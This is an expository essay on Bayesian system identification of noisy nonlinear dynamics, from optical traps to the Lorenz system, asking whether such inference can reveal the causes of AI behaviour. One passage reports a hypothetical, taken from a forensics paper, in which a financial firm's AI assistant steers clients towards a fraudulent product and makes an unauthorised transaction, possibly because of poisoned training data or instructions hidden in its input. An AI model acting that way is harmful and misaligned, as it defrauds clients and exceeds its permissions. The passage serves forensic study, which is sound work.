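# Bayesian identification of noisy nonlinear dynamical systems, and whether it can recover the internal causes of an AI system's behaviour

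## What is being inferred, and from what data

System identification means inferring the rule that governs a system's motion from a record of that motion. The rule is usually an equation that gives the rate of change of some quantities in terms of their present values. Many systems are noisy, so the same starting point leads to a different path each time. Many are also nonlinear, so effects are not proportional to their causes, and a small change can shift the system into a different kind of motion. Bayesian system identification assigns a probability to each candidate equation and revises these probabilities as data come in. Smelyanskiy, Luchinsky and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of stochastic nonlinear dynamical models from trajectory measurements*, mention molecular motors, semiconductor lasers and epidemics as subjects for noisy nonlinear models, and note that in many important problems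 nobody can derive a suitable equation from first principles.

A trained AI system also leaves a record of its inputs and outputs, and people who investigate its failures want to know what inside it caused them. How far the physicists' methods apply to this problem depends on what those methods infer and from what data. A very small physical system illustrates most of the important points.

### A bead in a trap

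Picture a microscopic bead in water, held near one spot by a tightly focused laser beam. The beam acts like a bowl: the further the bead strays from the centre, the harder the light pulls it back. Water molecules meanwhile strike the bead from all sides and keep it jiggling. *Optical Tweezers*, a tutorial on such traps, gives the motion along one axis, which in slightly adapted notation is

dx/dt = F(x)/γ + √(2D₀) W(t)

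where x is the bead's position, F(x) the force of the trap, γ the friction of the water, and W(t) white noise, meaning random kicks that average zero and have no connection with the kicks before them. Close to the centre the force is −κx, with κ the stiffness of the trap. D₀ is the diffusion constant, which sets the strength of the kicks. In the weakest of the three traps in *Optical Tweezers* (2020), κ was about 13.6 piconewtons per micrometre and D₀ about 0.21 square micrometres per second, and a displaced bead slid most of the way back to the centre in a millisecond or two.

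A system's *state* is the set of variables that fix the probabilities of everything it does next. The bead's state is its position alone, because friction wipes out its velocity almost at once. A pendulum needs two variables, angle and angular velocity, because one that is hanging straight down could be at rest or swinging through. *Drift* is the deterministic part of the motion as a function of the state, here the pull towards the centre. *Diffusion* is the strength of the random kicks and, when the state has several variables, the correlation between the kicks to each. The kicks themselves are *process noise*. They change the system's future, since a bead knocked to the left starts its next moment further left.

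Filming the bead adds *measurement noise*, which affects the recorded positions but not the bead itself. *Errors in energy landscapes measured with particle tracking* (Bogdan and Savin, 2017) separates two camera errors. The first is noise in the image signal, which would misplace even a motionless particle, typically by around 10 nanometres. That is a large error in the trap described above, where thermal kicks spread the bead only about 17 nanometres to either side of the centre. The second is motion blur, which arises because the shutter stays open for between 0.1 and 1,000 milliseconds, so the recorded position is an average over that time. In the paper's simulations, blur made some traps with a single low point appear to have two, much like the double wells in some published measurements. An experimenter who did not account for the blur would infer a second resting place that does not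 exist.

### The general equations

Smelyanskiy and colleagues write the general problem as a pair of equations:

dx/dt = f(x; c) + ξ(t)

y(t) = x(t) + ν(t)

The first equation describes the motion of the state x, which may now be a list of many numbers. The function f is the drift, and c is the list of unknown coefficients in it. The process noise ξ is white, with covariance matrix D. The diagonal entries of D give the strength of the kicks to each variable, and the other entries describe how kicks to different variables are correlated. The second equation describes the record, where y is the measured value and ν is measurement noise of intensity ε². The unknowns are c, D and ε. For the bead, c is the single number −κ/γ, the drift is cx, and D is the single number 2D₀.

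Over a short time h, drift moves the state by h times f, while the kicks add a random amount with variance hD. The shorter the step, the more the kicks outweigh the drift. In a tenth of a millisecond, a bead 17 nanometres off centre drifts back by about 1 nanometre, and the kicks move it by 6 or 7. A single step therefore carries almost no information about the drift, which has to be estimated by averaging over many steps.

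The second equation makes the simplifying assumptions that the instrument measures every state variable and that its errors don't depend on the motion. Motion blur breaks the latter assumption. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (Sale, Bülte and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form in which the instrument measures some function of the state, possibly with fewer components than the state has. For example, a protractor on the pendulum measures the angle but not the angular velocity. The coefficients can also vary. *A Tutorial on Time-Evolving Dynamical Bayesian Inference* (2013) sets up the same inference for weakly interacting systems whose deterministic part changes over time.

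### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Write M for one complete choice of the unknowns and Y for the whole record. Bayes' theorem then reads

p(M | Y) = p(Y | M) p(M) / ∫ p(Y | M) p(M) dM

The *prior*, p(M), represents what the investigator knew before the measurement, for instance that a trap's stiffness cannot be negative. The *likelihood*, p(Y | M), is how probable this record would be if M were the true system. The *posterior*, p(M | Y), is the product of the two, divided by the total of that product over all candidates so that the probabilities add up to one.

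Suppose the stiffness is either 10 or 14, with equal prior probability, and the footage is three times as probable if it is 14. The posterior probability of 14 is then 3/4. This posterior becomes the prior for a second stretch of footage, and if that stretch favours 14 by the same factor, the probability rises to 9/10. With many continuous coefficients, the calculation requires a search and an integral in many dimensions. Smelyanskiy and colleagues devised an algorithm that does most of this analytically.

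One reason to keep the whole posterior distribution, rather than report only the most probable model, is that a wrong coefficient affects every later step, whereas a kick happens only once. Sale and colleagues point out that in chaotic systems the error from a wrong coefficient can grow exponentially. Another reason is that the kind of behaviour may be uncertain, as well as its size. Near a bifurcation, a parameter value at which the type of motion changes, the posterior may include both models that settle down and models that oscillate for ever. A best fit just on the settling side would hide the possibility of oscillation.

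A narrow posterior can still be wrong, because it divides probability only among the candidates considered. In *Optical Tweezers*, the friction coefficient expected from the viscosity of water and the size of the bead was 19.4 piconewton-milliseconds per micrometre, and several standard methods gave values between 18.5 and 19.3 in the weakest trap. Bayesian inference gave 21.59, with a quoted error of 0.05. The formula behind that estimate requires a sampling interval much shorter than the trap's relaxation time, and its friction values are sensitive to the detector's exposure time. More footage of the same sort would presumably have shrunk the error bar without correcting the estimate.

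### Four things a fitted model may get right

Success in this field can mean four things. A model may *predict* well, giving the right probabilities for future observations. It may recover *hidden states*, such as the angular velocity that the protractor doesn't measure. It may recover the *equations of motion*, including both drift and diffusion. Or it may recover the *mechanism*, meaning the system's internal parts and which of them influence which.

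Different mechanisms can produce the same equations of motion. An electrically charged trap could pull a bead back exactly as a laser does, and with the same stiffness and friction, both would have the same drift. Footage of the bead, however long, would not show which trap was acting on it, but turning up the laser would. When the laser power in *Optical Tweezers* increased from 2.3 to 6.0 to 9.2 milliwatts, the stiffness rose from about 14 to 35 to 56, nearly in proportion. Such an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing the value it takes, links the restoring force to the beam in a way that no single recording does.

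Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, because different mechanisms in the brain can produce trajectories that an observer cannot tell apart. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) consider three such accounts of how a brain circuit reaches a decision. In the first, incoming evidence pushes activity around while the circuit keeps pulling it back to a resting point. In the second, the circuit adds up the evidence without loss, and in the third, its own dynamics carry it into one of two stable states. Recovering the hidden states is not enough to identify the dynamics either. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on a simulated nerve cell and found that accurate hidden states could come with wrong rates of change for those states.

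Kepler's ellipses are a clear example of prediction without mechanism. They predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, but they did not explain why planets move in ellipses and were no help with other problems. Newton derived the ellipses from forces and masses, using laws that also applied far beyond orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, repeated this episode with a *neural network*, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the outputs fit the examples. Their network had 109 million weights and was trained on ten million simulated orbit sequences. On new solar systems its predictions scored an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs.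 Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. A comparison model that was given the true masses, distances and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

This test shows how the network extrapolates after extra training, which is indirect evidence about what its weights compute when it predicts orbits. The failure was not inevitable, since *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that a similar network learns a Newtonian model when it can look back at only two observations, and a Keplerian one when it can look back at many. This makes sense because two successive positions are enough to give a position and a velocity, which is all that Newton's equations need. The same kind of network can therefore learn either model, and accurate predictions are poor evidence of which one it has learned.

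### AI systems as systems that move

The orbit network was a transformer, the design behind most of today's *language models*. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) describes a language model as a system whose next value depends nonlinearly, and partly at random, on its previous values. The model takes the tokens so far, up to a limit of roughly 100,000, and computes a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next. An exponential formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities, so logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for three candidate tokens become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Users can set a "temperature", which divides the logits before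 the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading token's probability in this example rises to 0.86.

The terms used for the bead fit a language model fairly well. With the weights fixed, the text so far is the state, since it determines the probabilities of whatever follows. The random draw of each token is process noise, because the drawn token becomes part of the text and affects everything after it. In discrete steps, the equations of motion are the probabilities of the next state given the present one. The bead had a simple mechanism and a state that was hard to observe, whereas a complete transcript shows a language model's state exactly but not the billions of weights that act on it.

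An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions as well as writing text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a loop in which a language model produces text, software turns the text into an action such as a database query, the outside world returns a result, and the result changes the state for the next round. That state includes the goal, the conversation, stored memory, the available tools and the condition of the environment, including the time. Drawing one different token can lead the agent to recommend escalating a case instead of asking the customer a clarifying question. How random the draw is depends partly on what is tracked, because computers draw tokens with a pseudo-random generator. Fixing the generator's internal state, along with the model, the input and the numerical details of the computation, produces the same text again.

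An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn what it has observed, and any goal it has, into an action. Agents rarely see their whole environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard theory, in which an ideal agent would keep a probability for every possible state of the world and update it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, though the exact calculation is usually infeasible. An investigator may therefore be using Bayesian inference to study a system that is itself doing something like Bayesian inference.

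The data available to investigators vary greatly with their access to the system. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) describe a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the store that the assistant consults, instructions that an attacker hid in its input, an update to the model, or weak checks on what it may do. The firm has the logs, prompts and records of tool use. The company that built the model has the weights and training data, so it can directly test whether the data were poisoned. A regulator who sees only inputs and outputs can reach only a less certain conclusion.

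*Logged behaviour* is a passive record of inputs and outputs, without the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the network computes. *Query access* is the ability to choose inputs and see the response to each. The difference is roughly that between filming the bead and pushing it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes query access as "black-box" and uses "grey-box" for a partial view of the internals, including logits, which give the output probabilities without the need to estimate them by repeated sampling. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to logs and prompts with no view of the internals, so these labels are a poor guide to what an investigator can observe.

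### Two meanings of causal structure

An explanation of why the assistant recommended the fraudulent product could describe which parts of the network, or of the software around it, influenced which others to produce that output. It could also describe the assistant's beliefs and goals. If the assistant relied on a corrupted document, it had, loosely speaking, a false belief about the product. If its poisoned training rewarded sales of the product, it had something closer to a goal of selling it. The recommendation could be word for word the same in both cases, but the remedies would differ.

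Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a closely related distinction between finding the algorithms and circuits that a system runs and finding its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. He applies the second kind of description broadly, even to a thermostat, which plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it has a mind. An engineer could also describe the thermostat by its sensor and switch, and both accounts would be correct. Neither follows automatically from the other, since devices with different parts can share a goal.

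Philosophers posed the second problem for human beings half a century ago. David Lewis asked how one could work out the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man named Karl from all the physical facts about him. In Donald Davidson's version, the interpreter has only behaviour to go on. An investigator with only a log of an AI system is in the position of Davidson's interpreter, and one who also has the weights is much closer to Lewis's. The question here is whether Bayesian inference can identify the components that produced an AI system's behaviour, or the beliefs and goals behind it, as well as predict that behaviour, when the investigator has only the log or can at most choose the inputs.

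## Estimating the equations from a fully observed trajectory

The inference is simplest when the record contains every state variable and the measurement error is much smaller than the random kick that the system receives between two measurements. For this case, Smelyanskiy and colleagues devised an algorithm that finds both drift and diffusion in a few rounds of linear algebra. The bead in the laser trap would not meet the condition on measurement error at ten thousand frames a second, since the kicks move it 6 or 7 nanometres between frames and the camera can misplace it by about 10. Faster filming makes the condition harder to meet, because the kicks shrink with the interval and the camera's errors do not.

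### From random kicks to a likelihood

Take one variable first. The record is a list of positions x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, spaced h apart in time. It has N steps and a total duration T = Nh. The algorithm treats each step as

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h f(mₙ) + zₙ

where mₙ = (xₙ + xₙ₊₁)/2 is the midpoint of the step and zₙ is the sum of the kicks during it. The kicks are Gaussian with mean zero and variance hD, and each is independent of the others.

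Any proposed drift f implies a particular sequence of kicks, because the equation rearranges to zₙ = xₙ₊₁ − xₙ − h f(mₙ). A proposal is poor if it requires kicks much larger than a Gaussian of variance hD would produce. The probability density of the whole sequence is a product of Gaussian factors, one for each step.

The likelihood needs the density of the recorded positions, which is slightly different. A density is a probability per unit of length, so converting from kicks to positions requires a factor for how far the formula stretches one scale relative to the other. If xₙ₊₁ were larger by a tiny amount δ, the midpoint would be larger by δ/2, and the implied kick would be larger by δ(1 − ½h f′(mₙ)), where f′ is the slope of the drift. The product of these factors over all the steps is approximately exp(−½h Σ f′(mₙ)). This is the *Jacobian* of the change of variables. The negative logarithm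 of the likelihood is then

−ln p(Y | M) = (N/2) ln(2πhD) + ½ Σ [ zₙ²/(hD) + h f′(mₙ) ]

apart from a small contribution from the starting position. With several state variables D becomes a matrix, and f′ becomes a sum of slopes, one for each variable's drift with respect to that same variable.

### Two updates in turn

A search over all possible drifts would be hopeless, so Smelyanskiy and colleagues write the drift as a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance:

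f(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + …

The *basis functions* φ can be as nonlinear as the problem requires, and choosing them well is a separate problem. The unknown coefficients only multiply these functions, so the negative log-likelihood is quadratic in the coefficients, and solving a set of linear equations gives its minimum directly. With a Gaussian prior on the coefficients, the negative log-posterior is also quadratic in them. The prior on D is flat.

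One complication remains, which is that the best coefficients depend on D and the best D depends on the coefficients. The algorithm starts from the prior's coefficients and alternates. With the coefficients held fixed, D is the average squared kick per unit of time:

D = (1/Nh) Σ zₙzₙᵀ

With D held fixed, the coefficients follow from three formulas:

Ξ = Ξ₀ + h Σ UₙᵀD⁻¹Uₙ

w = Ξ₀c₀ + Σ [ UₙᵀD⁻¹(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) − ½h gₙ ]

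c = Ξ⁻¹w

Here Uₙ holds the values of the basis functions at the midpoint of step n, gₙ holds their slopes, which come from the Jacobian, and c₀ and Ξ₀ describe the prior. The new coefficients go back into the formula for D, and the cycle repeats until both estimates stop changing. According to *A Tutorial on Time-Evolving Dynamical Bayesian Inference*, this typically takes only a few cycles.

These formulas differ in two places from those published by Smelyanskiy and colleagues. Their update for D, written in terms of the velocities (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)/h, is missing a factor of h, which would make the diffusion 500 times too large at a sampling interval of 0.002. Their reported noise estimates are accurate, and their one-variable appendix includes the factor, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula. They also call Ξ the covariance of the coefficients, but it is the inverse of the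 covariance. Ξ grows as data accumulate, so anyone who read it as a covariance would conclude that more data made the coefficients less certain.

The paper also instructs readers to replace the prior with the latest posterior after each cycle. Every cycle uses the same data, so ten cycles would count the data ten times. The coefficients would hardly change, but their error bars would be too small by a factor of about three. The tutorial avoids this by keeping Ξ₀ fixed until new data arrives.

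*Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) points out that with a flat prior, the peak of the posterior is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Most of the experiments below have so much data that the prior hardly affects the answer.

### Why the Jacobian term matters

The effect of the Jacobian is easiest to see in the equation

dx = −θx dt + dW

which is the bead's equation in units that make D equal to 1. The unknown θ is the strength of the pull towards zero. Once the system has settled down, its position has a mean square of 1/(2θ), so a stronger pull means a narrower spread.

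Suppose an analyst leaves out the Jacobian term and chooses the θ that minimises the squared kicks, with the drift evaluated at midpoints. The result is

θ = −Σ mₙ(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) / (h Σ mₙ²)

Since mₙ is the average of xₙ and xₙ₊₁, each term in the upper sum equals (xₙ₊₁² − xₙ²)/2. The intermediate positions cancel, leaving a numerator of (a² − b²)/2, where a is the first position in the record and b the last. If the true θ is 1 and the record lasts 100 time units, the numerator is typically about 0.5 in size and the denominator is about 50. The estimate is therefore within about 0.01 of zero, and a longer record brings it closer to zero.

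The midpoint includes half of the step's kick, so a kick to the right also moves the midpoint to the right. Steps to the right therefore tend to occur with midpoints on the right, as if something were pushing the system outwards. In this example, the spurious push exactly cancels the real pull.

The Jacobian term removes the error. The slope of the drift is −θ, and including it adds T/2 to the numerator:

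θ = [T/2 + (a² − b²)/2] / (h Σ mₙ²)

The denominator is close to T/(2θ), so the estimate is close to θ. In effect, the formula estimates the strength of the pull from how tightly the pull limits the spread caused by the kicks.

The analyst could also have avoided the problem by evaluating the drift at the start of each step. The position xₙ comes before the kick and is independent of it, so the estimate

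θ = −Σ xₙ(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ) / (h Σ xₙ²)

has no such bias. Its numerator exceeds that of the midpoint version by half the sum of the squared steps. For short steps that sum is very nearly DT, which is T here, so the difference is T/2, the same amount that the Jacobian term supplies. The term thus restores the start-of-step estimator.

The same holds for other drifts. Sugiura (2017), in *The Onsager–Machlup functional for data assimilation*, shows that the Jacobian equals 1 when the drift is evaluated at the start of the step. When the drift is averaged over the two ends, the likelihood agrees with the start-of-step one for short steps only if it keeps the slope term. These conventions are called Itô (start of step) and Stratonovich (midpoint). *Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling* (2025) likewise includes the slope term under Stratonovich and omits it under Itô.

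Mixing the conventions causes a bias in the other direction. Smelyanskiy and Luchinsky's *Inference of stochastic nonlinear oscillators with applications to physiological problems* prints an earlier version of the algorithm that evaluates the drift at the start of the step but also includes the Jacobian term. Coding it that way would give an estimate of about 2θ in this example.

Smelyanskiy and colleagues call the term crucial, which is true for a midpoint formula. In 1,000 simulations of the Lorenz system, described below, with 90,000 points each, estimates of a coefficient whose true value was 28 were systematically too low unless the term was included, when they became accurate. For one coefficient in a set of coupled oscillators, omitting the term produced errors of up to a few hundred per cent, which grew with the noise. However, the least-squares method in these comparisons also evaluates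 the drift at midpoints, so the experiments measure the error from omitting the term once midpoints have been chosen. Least squares with the drift evaluated at the start of each step would have avoided this particular bias.

Midpoints are still useful when measurements are noisy. *Learning force fields from stochastic trajectories* notes that measurement noise biases the start-of-step estimator, and uses the relation between the two conventions to avoid this bias. An error in the recorded xₙ affects both the position and, with the opposite sign, the step that follows, so the system appears to be pulled back towards the centre. With midpoints, the errors at the two ends of the step cancel on average.

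The correction in *Learning force fields from stochastic trajectories* (2018) then requires an estimate of the diffusion, and that estimate must separately account for measurement noise.

### Duration and sampling rate

*Asymptotic analysis in problems with fractional processes* (Chigansky and Kleptsyna, 2024) gives the likelihood for this equation when the record is continuous, as if the camera were infinitely fast. The likelihood is exp(−θ∫x dx − ½θ²∫x² dt), so with a flat prior the posterior for θ is Gaussian with variance 1/∫x² dt. Over a long record of length T, the integral is about T/(2θ), so the record determines θ with a posterior standard deviation of about √(2θ/T).

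For θ = 1, that is 0.14 after 100 time units and 0.014 after 10,000. These figures are for an infinitely fast camera, so no real camera can improve on them by filming faster. The information each step gives about the drift is proportional to the step's length, so cutting the steps in half doubles their number without adding information.

Diffusion behaves differently, because the squared steps reveal it directly. Larédo and Tran (2020), in *Statistical inference for epidemic processes in a homogeneous community*, work through the same example and give an error variance of 2D²/N for the diffusion, which falls with the number of points even if the duration stays the same. They also show that, over a fixed period, no amount of extra sampling makes the estimate of the drift converge on the truth. With θ and D both equal to 1, the two formulas give:

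| Duration T | Interval h | Steps N | Spread of θ | Spread of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.14 | 0.0014 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 0.0014 |

The last two rows have the same number of data points, but the longer record determines θ ten times as precisely. Precision depends on how many times the system has had time to drift from equilibrium and return. For the bead in the weakest trap, which relaxes in about 1.4 milliseconds, a 1% error in the ratio of stiffness to friction requires about 20,000 relaxation times, or roughly half a minute of film.

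Slow sampling also biases the estimate of θ. With θ = 1 and h = 0.1, the start-of-step formula converges on 0.95, because the pull weakens as the system moves inwards during the step. *Non-parametric estimation of Stochastic Differential Equations from stationary time-series* (2020) shows that estimators that average the observed steps within small regions of the state space give biased drift and diffusion at any finite sampling interval, and that the bias disappears as the intervals and regions shrink. Faster sampling can therefore remove a bias in the drift, but once that bias is negligible, only a longer record improves the drift estimate.

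The formula for the spread of θ does not include the strength of the noise. Stronger noise obscures the pull, but it also carries the system further out, where the pull is stronger, and the two effects cancel. Smelyanskiy and colleagues point out that in the limiting case of no noise, a system at rest stays where it is, so observing it gives no information about its drift.

This cancellation happens only if the system would be at rest without the kicks. If it starts far from its resting point, its path back gives information about the drift, and Larédo and Tran show that the error then shrinks in proportion to the noise strength, even over a fixed period. If the drift pushes outwards, the path grows exponentially and the error shrinks exponentially with time. A chaotic system keeps moving even without the kicks, so noise would probably mostly hinder the inference.

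### The Lorenz system

The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaos, in which tiny differences between two starting points grow rapidly. With noise added, its equations are

dx₁/dt = 10(x₂ − x₁) + ξ₁

dx₂/dt = 28x₁ − x₂ − x₁x₃ + ξ₂

dx₃/dt = x₁x₂ − (8/3)x₃ + ξ₃

Smelyanskiy and colleagues simulated it without measurement noise. In the easiest test, they gave the algorithm the terms in each equation and used it to estimate seven coefficients and one noise strength from 4,000 points at intervals of 0.002, covering 8 time units, or about 13 oscillations.

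With weak noise (D = 1), the algorithm estimated the 10 in the first equation as 9.99, the 28 as 27.87 and the 8/3 as 2.698. With D = 1,600, the estimates were 9.90, 28.30 and 2.841, so the worst error was about 6.5%. It estimated the noise amplitude, the square root of D, more accurately, at 39.91 when the true value was 40. This fits the one-variable example, since 4,000 points are plenty for estimating the diffusion but 8 time units are a short record for estimating the drift. The paper gives no error bars for these single runs.

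In other runs the team followed the estimate of the coefficient 28 as the record grew. Its variance dropped sharply once the record covered one full oscillation, about 0.6 time units. When they multiplied the noise intensity by 10,000, they needed at least 250 times as many points to bring the error below 1%. With the weaker noise it had been 0.015%. Most of the increase in points came from sampling 100 times as often, since the record was only 2.5 times as long. If the error grows with the square root of D/T, as the formula for Ξ implies when the noise does not much alter the range of the motion, the predicted error is 0.95%, which agrees well with the result.

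In a harder test, the algorithm was not given the form of the equations. Each variable's drift could contain all three variables, their squares and their products, which makes 27 coefficients, and the diffusion matrix added 6 more unknowns. The simulations produced 200 blocks of 600,000 points at intervals of 0.005. With weak noise (intensity 0.3 to 0.5), every error was below 1%. The algorithm estimated the −1 in the second equation as −1.005, and its coefficients for linear terms absent from the true equations were all at most 0.0052 in size.

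The strong-noise version had intensities of 1,500 to 1,700, and its linear coefficients came out as follows:

| Drift of | Coefficient of x₁: true, estimated | Coefficient of x₂: true, estimated | Coefficient of x₃: true, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −10, −10.55 | 10, 10.77 | 0, 0.065 |
| x₂ | 28, 27.53 | −1, −0.194 | 0, 0.001 |
| x₃ | 0, −0.43 | 0, 0.596 | −2.667, −2.759 |

Smelyanskiy and colleagues describe this as an accurate reconstruction, which is fair for the quadratic terms they list, all within about 0.02 of the truth, and for the large linear terms. But the fitted damping of x₂ is only a fifth of its true value, and the fitted equations make x₃ respond directly to x₁ and x₂, when in the true system it responds only to their product. Someone who read the fitted equations literally would wrongly conclude that x₁ affects x₃ even while x₂ is zero.

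In all three equations, the estimated coefficient of x₁ is too low, by 0.43 to 0.55, and the coefficient of x₂ is too high, by 0.60 to 0.81. These two variables tend to rise and fall together, so the errors partly cancel in the total drift. The fitted equations can therefore give roughly the right motion while misstating how much x₁ and x₂ each contribute to it.

The sampling interval is a likelier cause of these errors than a shortage of data, which would not produce errors this large. By the formula for Ξ, random error in the coefficient of x₂ should be of the order of 0.1 for a single block, and far less for all 200. The diffusion estimates are also too high by 0.8% to 1.5%, whereas random error from one block would be about 0.2%. At this noise level the kicks move each variable by nearly 3 units in a single step, compared with about 0.05 in the weak-noise runs at the same interval, so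 the midpoint is a poor estimate of where the system was during the step. The team found that longer records could make the estimates arbitrarily accurate if the interval was short enough, but 0.005 was probably too long for noise this strong.

### Five coupled oscillators

For a larger problem, Smelyanskiy and colleagues simulated five van der Pol oscillators, which keep swinging because their friction becomes a driving force near the centre. Each has a position u and a velocity v, and each pushes on the others. The algorithm modelled each of the five velocity equations with 30 basis functions, so it had to estimate 150 coefficients as well as the 15 independent entries of the diffusion matrix. From 50 blocks of 150,000 points, it estimated all the listed coefficients of the first oscillator to within 1%. For example, it estimated one coupling as −0.6033, and the true value was −0.60.

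In this experiment the algorithm had the full state to work with and did not have to infer any hidden variables. The paper describes this as partial observation because only the velocities are measured, but it also assumes that the positions are known and that velocity is the rate of change of position. The experiment is evidence that the algorithm can handle many coefficients.

An earlier run by Smelyanskiy and Luchinsky, with 115 unknowns, is a useful check on the error bars because they report eleven estimates for the fourth oscillator with their standard deviations. They claim an accuracy better than 1%, but they estimated one coupling as −0.069 when its true value was −0.075, an error of 8%. The standard deviation of that estimate was 0.0046, so an error of this size is not unusual. All eleven estimates lie within two standard deviations of the true values, which is about what we would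 expect if the error bars are accurate.

### Couplings that change over time

So far the coefficients have been constant, but in living things they rarely are. The heart's rhythm, for example, changes over minutes. Ordinary Bayesian updating handles this badly because each new stretch of data narrows the posterior, until it is so narrow that new data can barely change it.

*A Tutorial on Time-Evolving Dynamical Bayesian Inference* deals with this by cutting the record into windows. The posterior from each window becomes the prior for the next, with the same centre but a larger variance for each coefficient. The analyst chooses how much variance to add. In the tutorial's main example, the added variance corresponds to a standard deviation 0.2 times the existing one, so each coefficient's variance rises by 4%. Adding more lets the estimates follow faster changes but also increases random error.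 The tutorial says an analyst could try a range of amounts in each window and keep the best, but warns that this would be very slow.

The example has two oscillators, each described by its phase, an angle that gives its place in the cycle:

dφ₁/dt = ω₁(t) + a₁ sin φ₁ + a₃(t) sin φ₂ + ξ₁

dφ₂/dt = ω₂ + a₂ sin φ₁ + a₄ sin φ₂ + ξ₂

The frequency ω₁ rises and falls over 11 minutes and the coupling a₃ over 14 minutes, so both are nearly constant within a 40-second window. In one window, the method estimated ω₁ as 2.026 and a₃ as 1.054, when the true values were 2.032 and 1.013. It estimated a₂ as −0.014, when the true value was zero because the first oscillator had no influence on the second.

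An analyst can also use the inferred coefficients to tell why oscillators that had been moving in step slipped apart. Either the coupling weakened or an unusually large random kick knocked them out of step. If the oscillators would stay in step under the equations with the inferred coefficients and no noise, then noise caused the slip.

The method becomes unreliable while the oscillators remain synchronised, because their phases move together and cover only a small part of the possible combinations. The tutorial reports that individual coefficients can be far from their true values, even though together they still describe a synchronised pair. A longer record of the same locked motion may not help, since it still contains no data on how either oscillator behaves when the other is at a different point in its cycle.

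Chaotic systems tend to visit more of their state space, which makes their equations easier to infer. In another of the tutorial's examples, a sender hides a binary message by varying the strength of a coupling between two chaotic systems. The receiver, who knows every term in the equations and records every variable, recovers the message by inferring the coupling strength in each time window.

Physiologists rarely have such complete information. Researchers have used the time-evolving method to study how the coupling between heart and breathing changes with age. In an earlier application, *Nonlinear Statistical Modelling and Model Discovery for Cardiorespiratory Data*, Smelyanskiy, Luchinsky and colleagues filtered a single recording of blood pressure in a central vein into a slow part, due to breathing, and a fast part, due to the heartbeat. They treated each part as an oscillator and calculated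 the two missing variables from rates of change. In the fitted model, breathing affected the heart much more strongly than the heart affected breathing, as they expected. The three coupling coefficients were 2.2, 0.27 and −8.67 in the equation for the heart, and 0.12, 0.048 and −0.066 in the equation for breathing.

To test these figures, the team simulated a system with those coefficients, added its two oscillations into one signal and analysed that signal in the same way. The algorithm estimated the coefficient of 2.2 as 6.32, and the noise in the breathing equation as 0.017 instead of 0.18. The heart's coefficients were still much larger than those for breathing, so the analysis recovered the direction of the stronger influence but not its size. When the team gave the algorithm all four simulated variables, every estimated coupling was within 10% of its true value. Most of the error had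 therefore come from splitting one signal into two oscillations and reconstructing the unmeasured variables.

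## Measurement error and hidden states

Measurement error can badly distort the fitted equations even when the instrument records every variable.

### What happens when an analyst ignores the error

In the earlier equation dx = −x dt + dW, the true rate of return to zero is 1, the variance of x is 0.5, and the correlation between positions a time h apart is e^(−h). With perfect readings, an analyst could find the rate by dividing the logarithm of the correlation between successive readings by −h.

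Now suppose that each reading contains an independent error of variance 0.05. The errors raise the variance of the readings to 0.55. They leave the covariance between successive readings at 0.5e^(−h), because the error in one reading has no connection with the error in the next. The correlation drops to e^(−h)/1.1, and the inferred rate becomes

1 + ln(1.1)/h

The estimated decay rate is 1.10 at a sampling interval of 1, 1.95 at 0.1 and 10.5 at 0.01. Finer sampling makes the error worse because the noise removes the same 9% of the correlation at any interval, and the analyst attributes that loss to decay over a shorter and shorter time. A longer record doesn't help. The diffusion estimate is also wrong. At an interval of 0.01, the average squared step per unit of time is about 11, when the true value is 1.

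The record contains enough information to correct this. The covariance between readings two steps apart is also free of the error, and its ratio to the one-step covariance is e^(−h), which gives the right rate. This method requires the drift to be linear. A more general remedy is to treat the true trajectory as another unknown.

### Integrating over the trajectory

Write X for the whole true trajectory. The likelihood of the record Y under a model M is then

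p(Y | M) = ∫ p(Y | X, M) p(X | M) dX

The first factor is how probable the readings would be if the system had followed X, and the second is how probable X is under the model. The integral adds up their product over every path the system might have taken. With 10,000 readings of a single variable, the integral has 10,000 dimensions, so calculating it directly is infeasible.

A *filter* avoids this by working through the readings in order, as Galioto and Gorodetsky (2020), in *Bayesian System ID*, set out. It always holds a probability distribution for the present state, given the readings so far, and repeats three steps:

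1. Predict: move the distribution forward with the model's drift, and widen it to allow for the new kick.
2. Compare: work out from this forecast how probable the next reading was.
3. Update: use Bayes' theorem to revise the distribution of the state in the light of that reading.

The product of the probabilities from the second step is exactly the likelihood p(Y | M).

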